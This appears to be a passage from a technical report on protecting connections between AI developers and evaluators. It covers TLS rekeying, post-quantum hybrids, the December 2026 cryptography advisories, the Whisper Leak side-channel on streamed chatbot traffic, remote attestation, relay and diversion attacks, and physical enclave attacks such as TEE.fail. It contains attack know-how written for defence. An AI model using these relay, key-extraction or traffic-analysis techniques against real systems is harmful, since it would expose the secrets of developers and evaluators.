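In TLS 1.3, a message called KeyUpdate partly protects long connections. Each side puts its current key k₀ through a one-way function H to get k₁ = H(k₀), then deletes k₀. The next update gives k₂ = H(k₁). A thief who takes k₅ can't reverse H to get k₄, so earlier traffic is safe, but she can calculate k₆ and every later key the same way the two machines do. Rekeying also limits how much data any one key encrypts. For AES-GCM, the most common cipher, the TLS standard sets the limit at about 24 million full-sized records, or some 390 gigabytes, which a copy of a large model's weights could exceed.

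Recovery after a compromise is a separate property, the ability to lock out a thief who has stolen the current keys. It requires a new secret that she doesn't know, which a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange supplies. SSH can run this exchange during a connection, and its standard recommends doing so after every gigabyte or every hour. Standard TLS 1.3 can't, so the machines have to close the connection and complete a full handshake without a ticket. A new exchange won't lock the thief out if her malware is still on the machine, because it will read the new key too, or if she has the private signing key, because she can intercept the next handshake. Administrators therefore have to clean the machine and replace its long-term keys before they reconnect.

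### Recorded traffic and quantum computers

Forward secrecy protects against stolen keys, but not against advances in mathematics or hardware. An attacker who records a session today has both public Diffie-Hellman values, and can calculate the session key from them if she ever becomes able to solve the discrete logarithm problem. A large quantum computer could do this with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, which breaks RSA, ordinary Diffie-Hellman and X25519. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) notes that the largest number a quantum computer has factored "without cheating" is 15, but warns against taking comfort from that. By conservative estimates, quantum computers would be capable of useful code-breaking within three years of overtaking ordinary computers at factoring.

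Whether this matters for a session depends on how long its contents must stay secret. A model's weights lose value as better models appear, but an evaluator's notes on how a model helps with biological weapons might still be dangerous in fifteen years.

Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* explains that TLS uses three kinds of algorithm. The ciphers that encrypt the data already resist quantum attack. Key agreement is the most urgent to replace, because attackers can store traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Signatures have been less pressing, because an attacker who learns to forge one in 2035 can't interfere with a session from 2026.

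The replacement key agreement method is ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in August 2024. Its public key is essentially a large set of equations whose answers contain small random errors. The errors prevent school algebra from solving the equations, and the best known methods take far too long at the sizes in use, even on a quantum computer. Mathematicians call this lattice cryptography because the problem can be restated in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM uses structured lattices, in which the numbers follow a pattern that keeps keys small and calculations fast. The client sends a fresh public key, and the server uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the client can decrypt.

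ML-KEM is much younger than X25519, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it. A hybrid therefore runs both and derives the session key from the two secrets together, so an attacker has to break both. The main drawback is larger messages. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for ML-KEM-768, the middle of three strengths, compared with 64 for X25519.

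| Key exchange | Client sends | Server sends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 2,272 bytes |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes | 2,336 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 3,136 bytes |

The hybrid key exchange adds two kilobytes, which is trivial compared with the size of a model's answers, but its ClientHello often no longer fits into one network packet, and some older firewalls mishandle the second packet. The hybrid is already common on the web. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* reports Cloudflare's figure that 73 percent of human traffic on its network uses post-quantum encryption. That figure excludes automated programs, which send most of an evaluator's requests.

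### The warnings of December 2026

Two pieces of news came out within two days of each other, one about the cryptographic systems people use now and one about the lattice methods that will replace them. They are easy to confuse.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to the NSA (2026), frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency said that these discoveries and quantum computing together pose a significant threat, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. It did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries.

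On the same day, the NSA also signed a calmer statement with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The three judged that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that one statement is about attacks today and the other is about recordings decrypted later. Povolny may be right, but the risk from recordings is old, and the NSA wrote of recent discoveries. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that companies had been briefed on information not yet public. Outsiders can't tell from this which algorithm has a problem or how serious it is.

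Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded a day later. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the American advisory discussed a threat to "certain forms" of systems in use. The NCSC kept its target of 1 January 2031 for organisations with valuable data to finish their highest-priority changes, and advised them to adopt its post-quantum settings for TLS now. It recommended a measured approach for most users. CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* reported that the prime minister's office agreed the threat was neither immediate nor widespread.

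On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and its companion signature standard, ML-DSA. The algorithm is quasi-polynomial, which means its running time grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had assumed was possible. But the running time starts so high that the advantage appears only at sizes nobody uses. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the method is still dramatically slower than existing attacks at real key sizes. The company nevertheless has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, and more in unstructured ones.

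The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, checked the work. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, as saying that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of the standards. The panel still expects the attack to improve soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, and wants NIST to standardise more systems built on different mathematics. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards on 3 December. It also promised to retire the older algorithms faster but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

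The NSA's advisory probably did not follow from Anthropic's papers, although Otto (2026) presents it that way in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA tells operators to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards the papers concern, which it would be unlikely to do if the papers were the threat. Anthropic's attack doesn't affect RSA, as NPR notes in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the British agency regards the lattice work as separate from the unpublished discoveries.

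### What to configure today

iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA wants servers to use TLS 1.3, with post-quantum options switched on and the weaker elliptic-curve and Diffie-Hellman options removed. The agency accepts TLS 1.2 only as a recorded exception. National security systems must use ML-KEM-1024, and the requirement for quantum-resistant algorithms applies to new purchases from 1 January 2027. An AI company with no national security customers doesn't have to follow these rules, but the panel's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support favors the same settings.

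Because the developer and evaluator control both ends of their connection, they don't need to support old browsers and can refuse everything except TLS 1.3 with a hybrid key exchange. X25519 with ML-KEM-768 is the sensible minimum because so much software supports it. A hybrid of ML-KEM-1024 with the older curve P-384 is better where both sides support it.

The hybrid protects recorded traffic if the undisclosed discoveries turn out to affect elliptic curves, because ML-KEM would still be secure. It also helps if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on ordinary computers. It does not help against a future, practical version of Anthropic's attack, because the large quantum computer that attack needs would break X25519 too. For their most sensitive sessions, two parties who meet in person can also exchange a random 256-bit key, on paper or on a device, which both machines mix into every handshake.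 Neither kind of attack would reveal that key. The VPN protocol WireGuard has a setting for this and TLS has an extension for it, but the parties then have one more secret to guard.

Hybrid key exchange does not protect signatures. If the undisclosed weakness affects them, an attacker could impersonate one side in a live session. Until both sides can use ML-DSA, the NSA's interim minimum is RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384, according to TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica*. Signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, deserve attention sooner because the keys that check them may be impossible to change once the hardware is in a data centre, and a company that buys servers today may run them for years.

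### What encryption leaves visible

Someone watching an encrypted connection can still see which machines are communicating, when, and how much data they send. A TLS message is longer than its readable contents by a nearly fixed amount, so an observer can infer the length of the contents. Chatbots make this worse by streaming, or sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. This creates a long series of small packets whose sizes and timing depend on the text.

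*Whisper Leak* (2025), by Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or, measured how much packet sizes and timing reveal about encrypted conversations with language models. The researchers sent 28 models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing alone. For many of the models, the best classifier scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of target conversations it finds. The researchers also simulated a watcher looking for one such conversation among 10,000 others. For many models, the classifier could catch at least 5 percent of target conversations without raising any false alarms.

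For this attack, an observer must be able to see the network traffic and have a classifier trained in advance for the topic and the model, and the observer learns only the topic, not the words. But an evaluation is an easier target than a chatbot with millions of users, because an observer at the evaluator's internet provider may already know whose traffic it is, and evaluators often send hundreds of questions on one subject. The observer could infer from the traffic pattern that a developer is testing an unreleased model and that the tests concern, say, biology.

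McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in batches, and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral added random padding to their streamed answers after the researchers reported the problem. Evaluators can more simply turn streaming off, because a test script rarely needs to show text as it appears. The server then sends each answer whole, and an observer sees only its total length and how long it took. Padding every answer up to one of a few standard sizes also hides most of the length. For full protection, a VPN can send packets of equal size at a constant rate whether or not there is anything to send. This uses bandwidth all day, but text needs little of it.

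### What the theory guarantees

Cryptographers define precisely what a key exchange should achieve. In *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* (1993), Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced a definition in the form of a game, which others have since extended. The attacker runs the entire network. She can deliver, delay, drop, alter or invent messages, and start as many sessions as she likes. She may also demand some session keys and some parties' long-term keys, which stands for theft. Then she picks one session that she has not compromised in this way. A coin toss decides whether she gets the real session key or a random string of the same length, and she has to say which it is. The key is secret if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

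|Pr[she guesses right] − ½| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter in practice. So she can do no better than guess, which means that she has learned essentially nothing about the key.

The authentication half of the definition requires that if one party completes a session and believes its partner is B, then B took part, and both have the same transcript and key. Benjamin Dowling and colleagues proved in *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (2021) that the handshake meets a definition of this type, with weaker guarantees for early data. Their proof assumes that the underlying mathematical problems are hard to solve.

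Both halves apply only between honest endpoints. In the theory, an honest party follows the protocol and keeps its private key, its temporary secrets and the session key to itself. Forward secrecy relaxes this requirement for the long-term keys, which the attacker may have once the session is over. The theorem doesn't cover a session in which the attacker controls either endpoint, whether that endpoint is a person, a server or an AI agent. It also doesn't limit what an honest party does with the data after decrypting it.

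Most failures come from settings and surrounding software, so a reviewer should test a live connection rather than rely on the written policy.

| Require | Fault to look for |
|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 only | A server that still accepts TLS 1.2 for one old tool |
| Hybrid key exchange, confirmed in connection logs | A silent fallback to X25519 alone because a firewall or software library can't handle the larger first message |
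| Certificates on both sides, from an authority the two parties chose | A server that carries on when the client sends no certificate; a test script with certificate checks turned off |
| A fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange on every resumption | One ticket key shared by many servers and unchanged for months |
| Early data off | A performance setting that switches it on by default |
| A full new handshake on a fixed schedule | A debugging session open for days with only KeyUpdate, or with no rekeying at all |
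| Encryption that ends in the program that needs the data | A load balancer or office proxy that decrypts the traffic and forwards it in readable form |
| Session keys held only in memory | A debugging option that writes them to a log file |
| Padding, or streaming turned off | Packet sizes that follow the length of each token |
| Algorithms that administrators can replace | Firmware whose signature-checking key nobody can update |

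## Checking what hardware and software is at the other end

A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls the name on the certificate, such as eval.example-lab.com, and has no reason to inspect the computer. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of authentication gives no assurance about the underlying software and hardware. If an administrator replaces the program that deletes the evaluator's questions with one that keeps a copy, the certificate stays valid and the handshake still succeeds. The developer has the same problem, because the evaluator's certificate looks the same whether or not the evaluator's machine has malware.

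Remote attestation addresses this with a report on the machine's software, signed by its hardware.

### How a machine proves what it is running

Suppose the evaluator wants to send secret test questions to an enclave on the developer's server. Current server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its SEV-SNP. The details differ, but the checking procedure has five steps.

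1. The machine measures its software. As it starts up, each layer hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a record. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", then m₁ = H(0 ‖ H(firmware)), m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ H(operating system)) and m₃ = H(m₂ ‖ H(test program)). One changed byte in the firmware changes all three values. Software that starts later can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, because it would have to reverse H.
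2. The evaluator's machine sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Without it, the server could present a report from last month, before someone changed the software.
3. The chip puts the measurements, the nonce, the firmware version and some settings into a report and signs it with an attestation key. On AMD's chips, the firmware derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from its own version number. AMD certifies the matching public key.
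4. A program called a verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with a list of expected values.
5. If everything matches, the evaluator's machine sends the questions, or a key that decrypts questions it has already uploaded.

The software puts the nonce in a free field of the report. AMD's chips sign the contents of that field without interpreting them, so the signature does not show what the value means, and the verifier has to check that.

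Verifiers sometimes get these checks wrong. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists security advisories from companies that sell attestation software. In August 2026, the makers of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in enclaves, disclosed that it could accept an AMD report whose free field was empty or missing. The same month, Edgeless Systems disclosed that its product Contrast generated lists of expected values that failed to catch some substituted software. Both companies rated these flaws critical, although the chips had worked correctly.

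Start-up measurements also leave out anything the machine loads later, including the model. An enclave could report the right test program while running it on the wrong weights. To rule this out, the program has to hash the weights file while loading it and include the hash in a later report.

### Where the expected values come from

The measurement in an attestation report is a hash, such as one beginning 9f3c, and the evaluator needs to know which program has that hash. If the list of expected values comes from the developer, a match shows only that the server runs what the developer says it runs, so the evaluator still relies largely on the developer's word.

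Reproducible builds let the evaluator check independently which source code the remote software was built from. The developer supplies that code and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, and anyone who compiles the code with them gets a file that is identical, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because compilers insert the time or a folder name, or process files in an arbitrary order, so engineers have to remove each of these differences. The evaluator can then read the code, compile it, hash the result and look for that hash in the attestation report.

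An AI developer may refuse to show the code that runs its models because the code reveals their architecture. An auditor trusted by both sides could compile it in confidence and give the evaluator only the hash of the result. Alternatively, the developer could disclose just the part that handles the evaluator's questions, provided the rest of the software can't access them. Either way, every update produces a new measurement that someone has to check. The verifier must also stop accepting old versions with known security holes, or an attacker could reinstall one and still pass verification.

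### Two ways of routing a report

Reports differ between processors, and chip makers regularly issue new certificates and withdraw old ones, so many organisations leave the comparison to a separate verification service. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes the report can take. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

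In the background-check model, the server sends its report to the evaluator, who forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier beforehand and shows it to everyone who connects until it expires.

A passport saves time and can hide details of the developer's hardware from the evaluator. But if a passport is valid for a day and an attacker takes over the server an hour after the verifier issues it, the server can keep presenting it for another 23 hours. A background check can include the evaluator's own nonce, so the report is fresh, but the verifier learns who is connecting to whom and when. For a session involving secret questions, the safest choice is a background check with a verifier that the evaluator runs itself, because if the developer ran the verifier, the evaluator would again have to take the developer's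 word.

### Relay attacks and channel binding

Even a fresh report with the right measurements may describe a different machine from the one the evaluator is connected to. Suppose an attacker has stolen the private key for the server's certificate and can redirect the evaluator's traffic to her own server, which has no enclave. The evaluator's machine accepts the certificate and asks for a report with the nonce 7301. The attacker requests a report with the same nonce from the developer's real enclave and passes it on. The report has a real chip's signature, the correct nonce and the approved program's measurements, so the evaluator's machine accepts it and sends its questions to the attacker's server, where she can read them.

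She can also forward the questions to the real enclave and return its answers, so the evaluator gets the expected results and has no reason to suspect anything. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

Channel binding prevents relay attacks by including a value specific to the connection in the attestation report. A relay involves two connections, one from the evaluator to the attacker and one from the attacker to the enclave. If the enclave reports a value from its own connection, that value won't match the one on the evaluator's side, and the evaluator's machine rejects the report.

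The protection depends on which value the designers put in the report. Many systems use the server's public key. The enclave creates a key pair, puts a hash of the public key in the report and signs the handshake with the private key, which should never leave the enclave. An attacker can't complete a handshake with that public key unless she obtains the private key. If she does, she can sign her own handshake, and the real enclave's report will still match because the public key is the same.

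Gu and colleagues describe the attacker's needs with three letters. T is the ability to pass the identity check, usually with a stolen certificate key. R is access to a running enclave that the verifier accepts. B is a copy of whatever secret the report ties the connection to. An attack can succeed with

T and R, or T and B

although with R she must also be able to get the readable data out of the accepted set-up. If one key both authenticates the server and appears in the report, stealing it supplies T and B together. Separate keys force her to steal two secrets. If the second secret is new for each connection, she has to steal it again every time.

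A private key can leak from an enclave through a software bug or careless copying, and an attacker might also guess it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return poorly random numbers while signalling success. Keys made from such numbers could be predictable, so an attacker could learn one without breaking into the enclave. Nobody has shown that this flaw broke a particular attestation system.

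Dropping the certificate causes a different failure. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal called TLS-a. In both protocols, the server sends attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. The evidence shows that a genuine chip is running the right software, but not whose chip it is. An attacker can therefore divert the client to a different server that passes the same check, possibly one in the attacker's own building. To prevent this, the evaluator's machine has to require a certificate as well as attestation evidence.

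### Before, during or after the handshake

Designers also have to decide when the chip signs the report. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, compares the three possibilities.

| When the chip signs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | No change to TLS; many connections can share one report | The machine may have changed by the time the connection opens |
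| During the handshake | Both sides know the result once the connection is open | Slower handshake; no information about anything loaded later |
| After the handshake | Covers later changes and can happen repeatedly; no change to TLS | Something must stop the application from sending data too early |

Supporters of attestation during the handshake say that it saves a trip across the network. Markus Rudy's tests of Contrast, which Sardar quotes, suggest that this saving matters little over short distances. On AMD hardware, a median of 140 milliseconds passed between the first packet and the client's receipt of the report. On Intel hardware it took 1,020 milliseconds, and checking the report took another 340. Opening a plain connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. The saving is more noticeable between continents, where a round trip can take a tenth of a second or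 more, but it would hardly matter for an evaluation that runs for hours.

Rudy also found attestation during the handshake awkward to operate. Checking a report usually means contacting other servers, which can take longer than software allows for a handshake. When a check fails, TLS can send only a short alert, which is too little for an engineer to work out what went wrong.

### What the formal analyses found

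Researchers found the relay and diversion attacks with ProVerif, a program that searches a description of a protocol for ways an attacker who controls the network could defeat a stated goal. It treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, so the attacks it finds exploit faults in how the protocol combines its parts.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura used it to study identity and diversion. Sardar then studied relays with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet. They started from a model in which they had already fixed the diversion attacks, so any attack they found was a separate problem. They tried seven values that a report might include: the client's random number from TLS, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, an "early exporter" (a value TLS can derive from the client's first message), and three combinations of these.

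*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) examines whether each of seven values ties the attestation report to the Diffie-Hellman secret, to the keys that encrypt the handshake, or to the keys that encrypt the application's data. The last is the hardest to achieve and guarantees the other two. None of the seven values achieved even the first, although for values that include the server's public key, this result assumes that the server's private key has leaked. The proposed fix ties the report to the handshake keys but requires a change to a TLS message. The researchers doubt that attestation during the handshake can tie the report to the application keys on its own.

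The first public vulnerability record from this work, CVE-2026-33697, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that the attestation report was tied to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so anyone who extracted that key could relay the session. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity. MITRE's official record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), also rates the attack as highly complex and requiring local access, so an attacker could not simply run it over the internet.

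By September, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues had listed 14 published advisories and records. The problem is smaller than that count suggests, because seven entries concern software from one company, Privasys, three describe the original Cocos AI flaw, and the Contrast flaw that let substituted software through is not a relay attack. But the vendors' responses support the central finding. Cocos AI acknowledged the attack, Privasys switched to performing attestation after the handshake, and the members of an industry group archived their vulnerable demonstration code. According to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's system for private AI processing were still vulnerable. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without formal methods and had not found the relay attack.

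Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* disputes headlines that said the core of confidential computing was broken. Anjuna sells enclave software and has an interest in reassuring customers, but it is right that the researchers broke particular ways of combining attestation with TLS, not the hardware or attestation itself.

### The dispute in the SEAT working group

The IETF set up a working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) to standardise how attestation is combined with TLS. The group's founding charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to the key schedule, the procedure TLS uses to derive its keys. The two main proposals put attestation at different points. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, put it during the handshake, which they call early attestation.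 *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* puts it after the handshake. Four of the five people who wrote the first proposal also signed the second.

Sheffer and colleagues argue that the TLS software should handle everything. Security would then depend on one widely shared component instead of each application's own code, which tends to be less secure. Applications need at most a settings change, and they have information about the other machine's condition as soon as the connection opens. The design also keeps ordinary certificates, which avoids the mistake behind the diversion attack.

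In the August version of the draft, the attestation report contains a value that both machines calculate from the ClientHello, the ServerHello and the server's public key. Both machines put fresh random numbers and Diffie-Hellman values in the two Hello messages, so neither can make an old combination recur. An eavesdropper can copy the messages but can't use them to complete a connection, because she doesn't know the secrets used to generate the Diffie-Hellman values.

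Their critics answer that everything in this value is public. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues say that only a value derived from a secret shared by the two ends can stop a relay. The post-handshake proposal therefore uses the TLS exporter, a function that derives extra values from the session's secrets. The report contains

H(public key ‖ exported value)

and an attacker in the middle has two sessions with different exported values. The critics add that long sessions need attestation after the handshake anyway, so building it into the handshake as well is needless complexity.

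In January 2026, an earlier version of the early-attestation draft by Sheffer and colleagues derived the value from TLS's main secret. By March they had separated the value from the key schedule to fit the charter, according to their slides, *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*. This change helped with one objection but exposed the draft to the other.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the attacker is assumed to know. At the group's March meeting, Rudy cited Diffie-Hellman to argue that a leaked private key need not mean losing everything. Ionuț Mihalcea asked why the analysis considered only a leak of the server's TLS key, when a different key might leak. Sardar answered that this was the case in which the team had found the attack, and didn't deny that other keys could leak. The minutes (IETF, *SEAT Working Group meeting*) record no agreement. Rudy's point is persuasive, since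 TLS 1.3 was designed to limit the damage from stolen keys and attestation should not undo that.

Where the TLS software runs may matter more than whether the value is secret. If it runs inside the enclave and calculates the value there, an attacker who has stolen the private key can't make the enclave report on someone else's handshake. She could pass the enclave's own ServerHello to the evaluator, but then she wouldn't know the session key. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that if the TLS software runs outside the enclave, a compromised host can submit any value for the enclave to sign. They require the enclave to check that the value matches its own public key, but this doesn't help once the private key has leaked. An exported value doesn't obviously help either, because an attacker who has completed a handshake with the evaluator also knows that value and could submit it.

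The published proofs don't settle the question. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven values, but not the one in the August draft. The critics say a further paper is under review. Sheffer and colleagues say their design still needs formal validation.

Early attestation also lets any stranger who connects to an AI company's server read details of its hardware and firmware, because the server sends its report before it knows who the client is. Sheffer and colleagues suggest a passport that reveals only selected facts. With attestation after the handshake, the server can authenticate the client first.

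No standard exists yet for attestation in TLS sessions. The chairs of the IETF working group decided that it must adopt a list of use cases before it chooses a protocol. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows the use-cases document as the only one the group had adopted as of 20 September 2026, the date of the newest draft listed. The early-attestation draft was in its eighth version and the post-handshake draft in its fifth, both still as individual proposals. An older draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July. Two parties setting up a session now have to choose a protocol themselves, and attestation after the handshake is the safer choice because it needs no change to TLS and Google and Microsoft already use it.

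### Changes after the check

A report describes a machine only at the moment when the chip signs it. If the engineer keeps her debugging session open for a week, Monday's report doesn't show the machine's state on Thursday. Either side can ask for a new report during a connection if the software supports attestation after the handshake. TLS has a built-in way for a server to ask a client to authenticate again, but no built-in way for a client to ask a server, so Sheffer and colleagues are still considering several options for servers. The simplest is to open a new connection with a fresh report before closing the old one. Resuming with a ticket doesn't provide a fresh report, because the server doesn't present its certificate and evidence again.

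The interval between reports limits how long a change can go unnoticed. Judging by Rudy's figures, producing and checking a report takes about 1.4 seconds on Intel hardware, so a check every few minutes would add little overhead. But repeating the start-up measurements reveals only a restart with different software. If an attacker exploits a bug in a running program, m₁, m₂ and m₃ stay the same, so the new report also has to include measurements taken while the program runs, such as a hash of its settings or of any code it has loaded since start-up.

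Repeated reports on one connection may also come from different machines. At the March meeting, Jonathan Hoyland, who had formally analysed the post-handshake method, explained that the method ties each report to the connection but not to the other reports. Sardar thought measurements from a separate security chip would make up for this. A verifier can also compare the chip's identifier across reports, if the reports include one.

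Attestation after the handshake leaves a gap in which the connection is open but nobody has checked the machine, and an application might start sending secrets during that gap. IETF's *SEAT* (2025) reports that participants raised this objection at the group's Montreal meeting. Yaroslav Rosomakho, one of the group's chairs, suggested a separate layer that holds all application data until the check succeeds.

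Gu and colleagues built such a system, TLSLatch, and published it in September 2026. The client's machine holds outgoing traffic until the enclave proves that it created the server's Diffie-Hellman value for this particular connection. The traffic then flows through ordinary TLS. An attacker who has stolen the certificate key can't pass off her own Diffie-Hellman value as the enclave's. Applications, certificates and TLS software don't need to change.

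The team tested TLSLatch on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor and on clients running Linux, Windows and macOS. One-kilobyte requests finished 57 to 66 percent faster than with a system that puts one encrypted tunnel inside another. Requests of 64 megabytes took 44 to 82 percent less time than with a system that encrypts the contents a second time. These are the designers' own measurements on one type of server hardware. The results show that holding traffic doesn't have to be slow. But the hold covers only the start of a session, so long sessions still need repeated reports.

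### Physical attacks on enclave hardware

All of these protocols assume that nobody can forge a report. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine this assumption when the attacker has physical access to the server. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM. Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap and, with another partner, TEE.fail. All three attacks observe or tamper with the link between a processor and its memory.

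| Attack | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Readable enclave data on Intel; on AMD, a tampered virtual machine that passed attestation | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A machine's attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Attestation keys on Intel; private keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD | Under $1,000 |

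SGX, Intel's older technology, protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. TEE.fail was the most worrying of the three for AI companies because it worked on newer DDR5 memory and on up-to-date machines. The TEE.fail paper also showed that forged processor reports can undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run most large models.

Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than stealing a single enclave's data because the thief can then sign any report on an ordinary computer. She doesn't have to enter the developer's data centre, since she can buy a server, extract its key at home and claim to be running the approved software. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip will accept her report until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key. If she also has a stolen certificate, she can impersonate the developer's enclave.

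Intel and AMD replied that attacks such as WireTap and TEE.fail are outside the threats their products are designed to resist. Neither company assigned them a vulnerability number, so they have no severity score. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues compare the missing scores with the 7.5 given to the Cocos AI relay attack, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is unfair, because a missing score means the vendors excluded the attack and does not show that it does little harm.

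The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attack. A company that wants to resist the strongest states can't accept this exclusion, because those states can bribe a technician or intercept a delivery. Enclaves can still be one layer of its defence, inside a building with guards and sealed equipment.

A developer that protects its weights with enclaves in its own data centre can control who touches the machines. An evaluator who sends secret questions to those machines has no such control, because the developer has physical access, which the chip makers' promises don't cover. Using a data centre run by a third party would reduce this problem, but both sides would then have to trust its staff.

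Verifiers can also restrict which chips they accept. The evaluator gets a list of the identifiers of the processors in the agreed building and rejects reports from any other, so a key extracted from a second-hand server is useless. Participants in the SEAT discussions have asked how anyone would obtain a trustworthy list. The developer can supply one, but an evaluator who suspects the developer needs the cloud provider or an inspector to confirm it. Even a correct list doesn't help if someone has extracted a key from one of the listed machines.

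Only the chip makers can provide a lasting fix. Memory encryption can resist these attacks if it never encrypts the same data the same way twice and detects any change or replay. Early versions of SGX did this for a small area of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection in its server chips to support much larger memories, and restoring it would reduce speed and take up space.

### What a verifier must check

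The order matters because later checks rely on facts that earlier ones establish. A measurement, for instance, means nothing until the verifier knows that a real chip signed it. For an evaluator connecting to a developer's enclave, the order is:

1. Check the server's certificate and its signature on the handshake, and accept only the authority the two parties chose.
2. Check that the signature on the report leads back to the chip maker's root key, that the maker has not revoked the attestation key, and that the chip is on the agreed list.
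3. Calculate the value that ties the report to this connection and this nonce, and compare it with the one in the report. Reject a report in which the field is empty.
4. Check that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off, since a debug mode can let the operator read the enclave's memory.
5. Compare the measurements with values from a build that the evaluator or a trusted auditor has reproduced, including the hash of the weights if the test depends on a particular model.
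6. Release the questions or the decryption key, and nothing before this point.
7. Ask for a new report at a fixed interval, confirm that it comes from the same chip, and close the connection if it is late or wrong.

If the developer also wants to know what the evaluator's machine is running, its server makes the same checks in reverse.

The evaluator still has to trust the chip maker, which certifies the attestation keys, decides when to revoke them and writes the firmware that fills in the reports. Anyone with the source code can rebuild the program in the enclave, but few people can confirm that a finished processor matches its design. Two parties who don't want to depend on one company can split the decryption key between an Intel machine and an AMD machine, each of which releases its half only after its own check. A dishonest maker could then obtain only half the key, but the questions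 would still be readable on the machine that joins the halves.

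## Granting, limiting and ending a session

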